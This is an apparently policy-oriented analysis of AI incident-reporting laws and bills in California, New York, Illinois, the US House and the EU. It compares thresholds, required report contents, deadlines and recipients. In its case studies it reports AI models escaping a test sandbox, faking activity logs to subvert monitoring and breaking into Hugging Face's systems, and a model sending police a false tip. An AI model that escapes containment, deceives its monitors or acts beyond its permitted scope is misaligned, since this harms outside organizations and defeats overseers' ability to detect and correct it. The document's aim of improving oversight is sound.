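| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Safety framework; internal-use summaries; yearly audit; registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |
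| AI Incident Reporting Act | Covered developer | Left to the Commerce Department | Reports of the bill's seven kinds of activity |

To register, a company files a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and a contact for officials. Illinois requires this from January 1, 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because only large developers register, a state may not know that a smaller frontier developer exists, so it may not notice when that developer fails to file a report.

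New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption makes little difference for now.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that three companies offer their models in the EU and in all three states:

- **Alder** has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It had $600 million in revenue last year, its best year so far.
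- **Birch** has trained an identical model and lets people use it for free. It has spent $3 billion on AI development in the past three years and has no revenue.
- **Cedar** has trained a very capable model with only 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Law or bill | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Exempt |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Exempt |
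| SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Large if it has spent at least $1 billion in 36 months; otherwise frontier developer | Frontier developer | Exempt |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Depends on Commerce | Depends on Commerce | Depends on Commerce; likely covered under a capability test |

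Alder and Birch have the same model, but under state law only Alder has to publish a safety framework or tell officials about risks from internal use. Birch must report critical safety incidents, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act penalizes a developer of its size for failing to do so.

Birch passes the FRONTIER Act's spending test but is not in the higher tier, because a company also has to pass the revenue test and Birch has no revenue. Birch would still have to report incidents and publish a transparency report, and it could face a penalty for not doing so. The transparency report covers risk assessments that a developer carries out under its safety framework, but Birch would not need to have a framework, so that part of its report could be blank.

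A company with few paying customers can still expose many people to its model, although lawmakers might defend the revenue requirement by assuming otherwise. Birch, for example, gives its model away. Models used internally can also cause harm without any customers being involved, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Dropping the revenue requirement for the large tier would solve the problem, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

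Relying on compute alone can miss dangerous models. The American laws would exempt Cedar's model even if it were better at hacking than Alder's. SB 53 does encourage companies to report incidents involving smaller models, but only if they have also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which Cedar has not. The EU would cover Cedar because its threshold is ten times lower, but the lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger.

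### Thresholds that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider an increase at least every two years and publish the decision and the reasons for it. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published.

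The best argument for this limit is that Congress should decide whether to bring new companies under a law. Without the limit, an official could impose reporting duties on many small developers that had planned their businesses on being exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If the projection of 200 models by 2030 is right, the threshold would have to rise to keep coverage that narrow. The revenue and spending figures will also need to rise with inflation.

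But the number of models above a threshold doesn't measure how dangerous each one is. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be at least as capable as one trained with the same amount in 2026. Exempting the later model would make sense only if people had become better at defending against what it can do, for instance by fixing the software flaws it can find.

Meanwhile, dangerous capabilities may become possible with less computing. Suppose a certain hacking ability requires 2 × 10^26 operations today and better methods halve the requirement each year. After one year, a developer could reach that ability with exactly 10^26 operations and be exempt, because the bill covers only models above that figure. After two years, the ability would require 5 × 10^25 operations, the same as Cedar.

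The bill would require the official to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient training methods. Meeting those requirements could easily mean lowering the compute threshold, which the official would have no power to do. Congress could lower it but has yet to pass any law of this kind. States might not be able to make up for this either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

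Allowing the official only to raise thresholds is therefore reasonable for the dollar figures but a mistake for compute. Congress could limit the risk of overreach by letting the official designate individual models below the compute threshold, with published reasons and a right of appeal. This would protect small developers from a general expansion of coverage, and Cedar would not be exempt merely because it had trained its model efficiently.

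California officials have no power to raise or lower the thresholds. The Department of Technology makes recommendations, and the legislature decides on any changes. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

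### Businesses that use AI models

Cedar's customers might notice a dangerous failure that Cedar has no duty to report. Businesses that use a model in their own products or operations, called deployers, often see consequences that the developer cannot, but the state laws do not cover deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

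It would be sensible to base deployers' reporting duties on what they use AI for. Covering every deployer would be excessive, because it would include a bakery with a chatbot on its website. A hospital that relies on a model for diagnosis, or an electricity company that uses one to operate equipment, could be required to report serious failures. The EU takes this approach for high-risk systems. Once its rules for those systems apply, their deployers will have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

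Deployers could report incidents to the developer as well as to the state, as hospitals already do with deaths linked to medical devices. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that had received a detailed notice from a hospital would find it hard to argue that it had not discovered the incident.

### Users, researchers and the public

New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, let anyone report a critical safety incident but require officials to review only developers' reports. The reporting forms also make it harder for the public to report, because California and New York require the same information from the public as from developers, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use. Members of the public can rarely know either. When Hugging Face announced its own breach,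 even it did not know that the attack had come from an OpenAI test.

Victims may not realize that AI was involved. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not tell the Philadelphia police until early October that its model had sent them a false tip in July. Until then, a public reporting channel would have been of little use to the police unless they had noticed something odd about the tip.

Outside researchers are better placed to report failures, since they can test a model repeatedly and describe how to reproduce a failure. But a researcher who gets around a model's safeguards may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and researchers who use the state forms get no protection against a lawsuit or a closed account. H.R. 9333, the House bill for a voluntary database of AI flaws, would give researchers a more suitable place to report. The database's usefulness would depend partly on whether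 developers promised not to punish good-faith testing.

### CSET's three channels

CSET, the Georgetown research center, proposes a single federal framework with three kinds of reporting. Organizations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under published guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own easy-to-use channel, which CSET calls citizen reporting. All reports would go to a body independent of the organization involved and include a standard set of information, with some variation between industries.

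CSET argues that each kind of reporting is not enough by itself. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Mandatory reporting includes only what the law covers, and the American laws do not cover Cedar's model. Citizen reports depend on what outsiders can see, and nobody outside OpenAI could have seen its agents exchange messages before they attacked Hugging Face.

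The case for combining reports from developers, deployers and the public is persuasive, because they see different parts of an incident. Deciding who must report is harder. CSET would put the mandatory duty on "relevant AI actors", using UNESCO's definition of an AI actor, which includes anyone involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life, from engineers to end users. CSET would therefore need "relevant" to exclude most of these people, but it leaves the details of the framework to later work.

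In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal database suggests dividing reports by severity instead. Reporting would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This is easier to apply than a list of actors, but it would make some of the most useful warnings optional. It could work alongside CSET's plan if developers also had to report the more serious near misses.

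SB 53 already has a small version of each reporting channel: mandatory reports from frontier developers, voluntary reports about those developers' smaller models, and a form for the public. California could improve the public form without expanding anyone's legal duties. The form could ask which product the person was using, what happened and when, and officials could decide how to classify the event legally. If 40 people using different apps described the same failure, staff could trace it to the model behind those apps and question the developer, even if none of the reported events qualified as a critical safety incident.

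## What a report must say and when it is due

Under SB 53, California asks developers and the public for the same four items when they report an incident: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on incidents, lists the same four. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

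### Five lists of contents

The FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar list, but the Commerce Department could add to it by regulation. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require more information about causes. A developer would have to report any attacker, method of attack, vulnerability or failed safeguard that it knew of or suspected when it filed.

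The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) lists nine items for an incident report. They include the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis. The analysis covers the model's inputs, the outputs that led to the incident, and any safeguards that failed. The developer must also state any actions it recommends to the authorities.

The OECD wanted a list of reporting fields that any country could use. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four sources, including the OECD's portal on product recalls and an independent database of AI incidents. They kept the 10 fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting,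 supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

| Item | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU Code | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of incident | Required | Required | Not listed | Start and end dates | Optional |
| Date of discovery | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Description | Short | General information | Detailed | Chain of events | Required |
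| Why the event qualifies | Required | Required | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Internal use | Required | Required | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harm and victims | Not listed | Not listed | Implications for national security or public safety | Required | Type and severity required; victims and amounts optional |
| Name of model | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Optional |
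| Cause | Not listed | Not listed | Known or suspected | Root cause analysis | AI system's role required; technical details optional |
| Developer's response | Not listed | Not listed | In later reports | Required | Optional |
| Advice to authorities | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Not listed |
| Related patterns or near misses | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Not listed |

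The state laws do not require a report to give the date of discovery, which is a serious gap. California's deadline runs from discovery, so Cal OES cannot tell from the required items whether a report is on time. Everhart and colleagues could measure how late medical device reports were only because manufacturers had given the date they learned of each event. Nobody could do the same study with SB 53's four items. Moran's bill has the opposite gap, since it requires the date of discovery but not the date of the event. Officials need both dates to work out how long a failure went unnoticed.

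Surprisingly, the OECD framework also makes the date, the name of the model and the name of the developer optional. This is probably because anyone can submit a report, and a member of the public may not know these details. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may need extra guidelines to get details of causes and remedies from people with privileged access. Their framework is therefore a better model for California's public form than for the one developers use.

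### The Hugging Face breach in four items

Suppose OpenAI had decided that SB 53 covered its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Its report could have looked like this:

| Required item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Date | July 9–13, 2026 |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | The models faked parts of their activity logs, which subverted our monitoring. Their unsupervised cyberattack demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. |
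| Short description | During a test of hacking ability, our models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. |
| Internal use | Yes |

These answers would probably satisfy the statute, but an official who had followed the news would learn little from them except that the models had faked their logs. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, some of which come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper:

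- How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did that take?
- How much time and effort did it take to stop the models?
- Had OpenAI seen similar incidents that should have warned it?
- How hard was the sandbox to escape?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those on public models?
- How soon did OpenAI alert the organizations affected?
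- Was any of the harm continuing?
- When would OpenAI resume testing, and with what protections?

The public has since learned part of the answer to two of them. OpenAI found evidence of the escape nine or ten days after it happened, and had noticed irregular activity as early as May. In August, the company published a technical report of more than 30 pages. OpenAI said that the models had attacked its own internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, and that it was centralizing its incident response and increasing its monitoring of models' reasoning. SB 53 would have required almost none of this disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

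A report under the EU Code would have answered more of the questions. Its root cause analysis should cover the sandbox, the instructions and the missing safeguards, and its item on patterns could reveal earlier warnings. But the Code has no item on how the developer detected the incident, which an official would most need to know to judge whether the developer would notice the next one.

Even a longer list of required contents would leave things out. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies set the contents of reports by regulation and investigate after a serious event, because officials often don't know what to ask until one happens. Both House bills would give the Commerce Department the power to set the contents by regulation.

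### When the deadline starts

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the ordinary deadlines in the three state laws as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The difference can be more than 12 days because the reporting periods start at different moments.

California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer with unusual logs could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The statute does not specify which applies if the developer learns the facts first, but the second starting point would have almost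 no effect unless the earlier moment counted. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use only the reasonable-belief test.

Under Moran's bill, a developer has seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This test resembles New York's but may be weaker. In New York, learning the facts is enough to start the reporting period. Under Moran's bill, a developer could argue that it had the facts but had not yet formed the belief. A court might not accept this argument, and a small change in the wording would prevent it.

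Under the EU Code, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The longer deadline for a death is reasonable because a cyberattack can spread while officials wait, and it may take days to find out that a chatbot was involved in a death.

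If OpenAI first heard of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, the Code's reporting period would have started only when OpenAI connected the breach with its own models two or three days later. A developer could abuse this rule by avoiding the news, but the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm.

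### A timeline from March 1, 2027

Suppose a developer learns at 09:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, that one of its frontier models has escaped its control, broken into a hospital's network and switched off an alarm. A patient was seriously injured, but the danger is over and the hospital's systems are working again. The developer immediately recognizes that this is a critical safety incident, so every deadline runs from that moment. It has signed the EU Code and must also comply with all three state laws.

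The table assumes that both House bills are law and that their reporting rules are in force. The last two rows show when a manufacturer would have to report a similar injury from a consumer product or a medical device. The dates do not account for any rule that moves a deadline falling on a weekend.

| Law, bill or code | First report | Updates | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, SB 315 | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | Optional in New York | None required |
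| FRONTIER Act | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | As necessary | None required |
| EU Code | Saturday, March 6 | By Saturday, April 3, then at least every four weeks | 60 days after the developer resolves the incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Monday, March 8 | When important new information becomes available | None required |
| SB 53 | Tuesday, March 16 | Optional | None required |
| Consumer products | Tuesday, March 2, or Tuesday, March 16 after a ten-day investigation | Full report follows | The full report |
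| Medical devices | Wednesday, March 31, or Monday, March 8 if urgent | If the manufacturer learns more | None required |

The Code sets separate deadlines for the breach and the injury, and the first report is due by the earlier one, which is for the breach. If the developer files the first report on March 6 and resolves the incident on April 15, its final report is due on June 14, 105 days after the discovery.

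If the model still threatened other patients, the first reports would be due sooner. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act would then require the developer to alert the police or a similar authority by 09:00 on Tuesday, March 2. Moran's bill would require faster reporting of any imminent or continuing risk of serious harm but would let the Commerce Department set the deadline.

Suppose the developer has all the facts on March 1 but its lawyers take three weeks to agree that the incident qualifies. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would still require a report by March 4. If a court accepted that discovery occurs only when the developer reaches that legal conclusion, California's report would not be due until April 6. The gap between the New York and California deadlines would grow from 12 days to 33.

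The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, have similar deadlines. According to Latham & Watkins, providers will have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if it may have caused a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement.

### Fast notice or accurate findings

Events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much a longer deadline improves a report's accuracy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company had not yet finished assessing the damage.

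A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI found evidence of the escape would have made its report due by July 21 or 22, about when the company first spoke publicly. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had reached more outside organizations and services than it first reported, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' finding about the faked logs did not come out until late August.

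A 72-hour report would therefore probably have left out some of the victims. A 15-day report, due on August 2 or 3, could have included them, but perhaps not the faked logs. Neither could have included the full technical findings, which took more than five weeks.

But this seems to measure the wrong thing if the first report is meant to protect people. An agency that knew by July 22 that OpenAI's models had been loose on the internet could have told other hosting companies to check their systems, without waiting for a complete list of victims. The case for speed is weaker if an incident is over and never left the developer's own network.

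Arnold and Llerena put less emphasis on speed than New York's law does. They think that only a small share of incidents need a rapid response, and that the deadline might be longer even for an event like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on containing it. This is a good reason not to demand a detailed report within three days, but a weaker reason to delay a short notice that one person could write in an hour.

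A more serious problem with fast reporting is that early statements are often wrong. An agency might warn the wrong companies, and a developer's lawyers might make the notice too vague to use. It would help if the form separated what the developer knows, what it suspects, and what it has yet to find out. Moran's bill comes close, since it covers "known or suspected" causes and directs the Commerce Department to allow for incomplete facts. The EU Code requires developers to record which information they do not yet have.

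### Reporting in stages

The usual answer to this conflict is staged reporting, in which a developer sends a short notice quickly and the full findings later, as nuclear plants do. Arnold and Llerena suggest that an AI developer file a simple notice if a full report would interfere with its response to an incident, then file the rest once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it.

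The EU Code has the most developed rules on the content and timing of reports. The first report contains seven of the nine items, while the root cause analysis and any related patterns can wait for later reports. If several similar incidents happen close together, the developer can include them in the reports on the first one, which should reduce paperwork when one flaw causes repeated failures.

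The weakness of the Code's system is that the final deadline depends on when the incident is "resolved". The Code considers an incident resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer will usually decide whether it has done so. If resolving the incident takes six months, officials get updates every four weeks but may not see a complete root cause analysis for eight months. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Requiring a provisional analysis by a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after the first report, would solve most of this problem.

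California's SB 53 gets neither the first report nor the follow-up quite right. It gives developers enough time to investigate but requires only what they could write on the first day. Developers may amend a report if they learn more, but the law's reporting provisions do not require them to, even if the first version turns out to be badly wrong. New York requires a faster first report but also does not require a second. Moran's bill would require follow-up reports on new information and on steps to reduce the risk, but it sets no deadline for a final one.

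### A common format

A developer reporting the hospital incident would have to send similar facts to three states and the EU, in different forms and on different days. If the authorities shared a machine-readable format with a labeled field for each answer, the developer could enter the facts once and each authority could extract what it needed. Officials could also search for every incident involving the same model or the same failed safeguard, and calculate how long developers took to notice and report each one.

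Dixon and Frase (2025) argue in *AI Incidents* that the contents of mandatory reports should also guide voluntary and citizen reporting. A shared format would let officials match a user's complaint with the developer's report.

The American rules fall short of this. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but two of the four items SB 53 requires in a report are free text. The FRONTIER Act would require a machine-readable format only for transparency reports, although the bill would let the Commerce Department set formats for incident reports too.

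On November 4, 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It follows the Code's nine items. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template lacks an obvious field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, it would be hard to use software to find the incidents still awaiting a root cause analysis.

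The OECD framework is closer to a common format because it specifies the type of answer for each field, such as a date, a checkbox or a choice from a list. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have selected "direct cause" for the AI system's role and "economic/property" for the harm. It could also have ticked a box to show that the incident was linked to several AI systems interacting, an important detail that SB 53's form does not cover.

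But the faked logs fit none of the framework's lists, so OpenAI would have had to describe them in free text. An official searching for "deception" could then miss a report containing the phrase "altered records". Fixed lists work best for familiar failures, and some of the most important AI incidents are likely to be new. The person reporting also chooses the severity label, such as "incident" or "serious incident", so two companies could rate the same event differently. Any common format would still need a written account and someone to read it.

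The optional fields would also make it hard to match reports of the same incident. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each reported the breach without giving a date or naming the model, software might have counted it as two incidents. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a regulator could reasonably do so for developers.

Standards bodies have taken part in the OECD's work, though the OECD is not one itself. Elham Tabassi of NIST co-chaired the expert group behind the framework, and a representative of the European body CEN-CENELEC contributed. The OECD planned to test the framework by accepting public submissions to its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports. It also planned to work with standard-setting organizations.

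In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) said it would align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". That guidance does not cover general-purpose models, so the EU could end up with one reporting format for an AI model and another for a hospital system built on it. If the model caused an injury in the hospital, officials would need a shared incident number or another common field to connect the two reports.

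## Who receives reports and what they may do with them

If a frontier model injured a hospital patient, its developer might have to report to three states, the European Union and, if Congress passed both House bills, two officials in the US Commerce Department. These recipients differ in how much they know about AI and in what the law lets them do with a report. A developer will consider both when it decides how frank to be.

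### The recipients

In California, Cal OES receives the reports. It mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts the portal for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, administers the state's RAISE Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the act lets the department write some rules of its own. Illinois's law also requires developers to report to the state, but it gives no agency explicit power to add rules.

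Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House, reports would go to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The earlier draft of the Great American AI Act relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST that evaluates AI models. According to Bullock, the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorized $100 million a year for it, and put it in charge of the transparency and auditing rules.

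In October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting them. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA opened their own voluntary reporting channels. Congress has not passed a reporting law for AI developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the task force.

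In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Makers of high-risk systems will report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, oversees the reporting of cybersecurity incidents under rules that took effect on November 1, 2025. Those rules concern networks rather than AI models, so they would probably cover a break-in by a model because of the damage, regardless of what caused it.

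The United Kingdom appears to have no general recipient for AI incident reports. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that this left the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an up-to-date picture of new kinds of failure. Shaffer Shane proposed starting with the government's own use of AI in public services, asking regulators where the worst gaps were, and possibly setting up a pilot database.

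### Expertise, power and trust

| Type of recipient | Examples | Knowledge of AI | Power over developers | Effect on frankness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency agency | Cal OES | Limited, but growing | Can alert others; cannot order a developer to change a model | Little to fear directly, though it can pass reports on |
| Regulator | New York's Department of Financial Services; European AI Office | Varies | Can write rules or demand information | Lawyers will probably edit the report |
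| Technical institute | NIST; CAISI in its present form | High | Almost none | Easiest to talk to |
| Security agency | NSA; Department of War | High on cyberattacks | Close to officials who can restrict a model | Depends on how those officials have behaved |
| Independent investigator | None for AI; the NTSB in aviation | Would have to build it | Can investigate but not regulate | Good, if it keeps its distance from regulators |

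An emergency agency is a sensible recipient if somebody has to act within hours, because it already works with the police, hospitals and local governments. But most of what a frontier developer reports will need an expert to interpret it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also criticizes the law for not making clear what will happen after a report to Cal OES. The agency is hiring, however, and its staff now includes Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment.

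New York's choice of its Department of Financial Services has some logic, though it looks odd. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to run a reporting system. Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. This objection is stronger against the state agency writing technical standards than against it receiving reports, which mostly requires a few good engineers and a working system for submissions.

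A technical institute can understand a report and has no power to punish the company that sent it. The drawback is that it can do little more than advise. The Great American AI Act draft proposed moving CAISI out of NIST and making it a regulator, which would solve that problem, but companies would trust it somewhat less. Bullock thinks the federal government needs to start building this capacity now, because it could not do so within months in a crisis.

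Developers have recent reason to be wary of federal officials. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock writes that the government acted because of a vulnerability whose severity was disputed, and that Anthropic got no due process. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model may hesitate to report it to the department that issued the order.

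Clearer powers, even if they are stronger, could help companies know what a frank report might lead to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days unless renewed, and the developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way.

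Nobody has created an independent investigator for AI. The closest substitute was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. An official body would need the legal power to choose its own questions.

Independence also matters for incidents that no developer will report. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting partly because of this demonstration. The developer of a downloaded model may have no logs of what it did. Reports would have to come from the owners of infected computers, who have no relationship with Cal OES or Commerce and would need some reason to contact either.

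### One federal recipient or several states

Supporters of a single federal statute think that differing state rules impose needless costs. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must preempt (displace) state law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect at least as much as it preempts.

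Both sides are arguing about AI law in general, and their arguments apply differently to reporting alone. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can file the same four items with three states at almost no cost. Conflicting definitions and deadlines are more expensive because lawyers have to analyze each event several times. A single recipient would also see every report and could notice that two companies' models had failed in the same way.

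The best reason to let states keep receiving reports is that the federal recipient may not do its job. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but those reviews could be cursory, and outsiders would struggle to tell because the reports are confidential.

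Bullock argues that Congress should preempt state law one subject at a time, and considers it reasonable to replace state rules on incident reporting with robust federal ones. The draft Great American AI Act went further, since for three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock concludes that it would have displaced many laws without replacing them with federal ones, including some on child safety.

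The FRONTIER Act, introduced after the draft, comes closer to Bullock's trade. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its preemption clause covers the same subjects the bill regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, so a state could still require hospitals to report failures of diagnostic models.

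One problem with the text is that, unlike the draft, it has no expiry date. Another is that it preempts state reporting rules for incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal duty to report applies only to frontier models. A developer like the invented company Cedar, whose efficient model falls below the compute threshold, would therefore not have to report under either state or federal law. Congress could close this gap by preempting state reporting rules only for models the federal rules cover.

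The third problem is that the word "new" is ambiguous. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. SB 53 would survive if "new" means created after the bill becomes law, but much of it would not if "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a court would start with the text. Companies might spend years not knowing whether to file in California.

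*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Two ways to share the reports

SB 53 offers a way to avoid duplicate reporting without federal preemption. Its reporting section, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, but if it breaks them, it also breaks state law.

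The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify, since they cover more events and have a shorter deadline. But the federal rule does not have to require developers to report to California, so the state could enforce a duty without receiving the developer's report, and would have to ask Commerce for a copy.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, offers a different compromise. It would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports and summaries of internal risks that developers send to Commerce. Those who opt in could also sue developers that break the federal rules. Developers would file once, and a state that distrusted Commerce could read the reports itself.

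The opt-in is better than leaving the states with nothing, but an attorney general's office is mostly lawyers, and the people who would warn a hospital or a water company work elsewhere. The bill does not settle whether an attorney general may forward a report to them. Each state that opts in also adds another copy of a document that might describe how to get around a model's safeguards. The opt-in would work better if it specified which emergency and cybersecurity officials could see a report, and under what conditions.

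None of these arrangements deals well with incidents that cross borders. SB 53 lets California share reports within its own government and with the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. It does not mention other states or foreign governments. If a developer told Cal OES that its agents had hijacked a German website, the clause would let the agency inform the federal government but not the German government. Moran's bill allows sharing among federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and also does not mention foreign governments.

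That gap could matter most in the first few days, when a foreign company may still be able to fix the vulnerability that a model exploited. With a modest addition, any of these laws could allow a short list of foreign cybersecurity agencies to receive technical warnings that omit the developer's name.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Reporting an incident to a government does not necessarily inform the people affected. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable", according to October articles in Fortune and The Business Times.

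No American AI law or bill discussed here would clearly have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police. The tip injured nobody, so it was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even for such incidents, SB 53 requires notice to the police or a similar authority only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Moran's bill might have covered the tip if the model had been trying to get around its controls, but the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill's clause on sharing covers only federal agencies.

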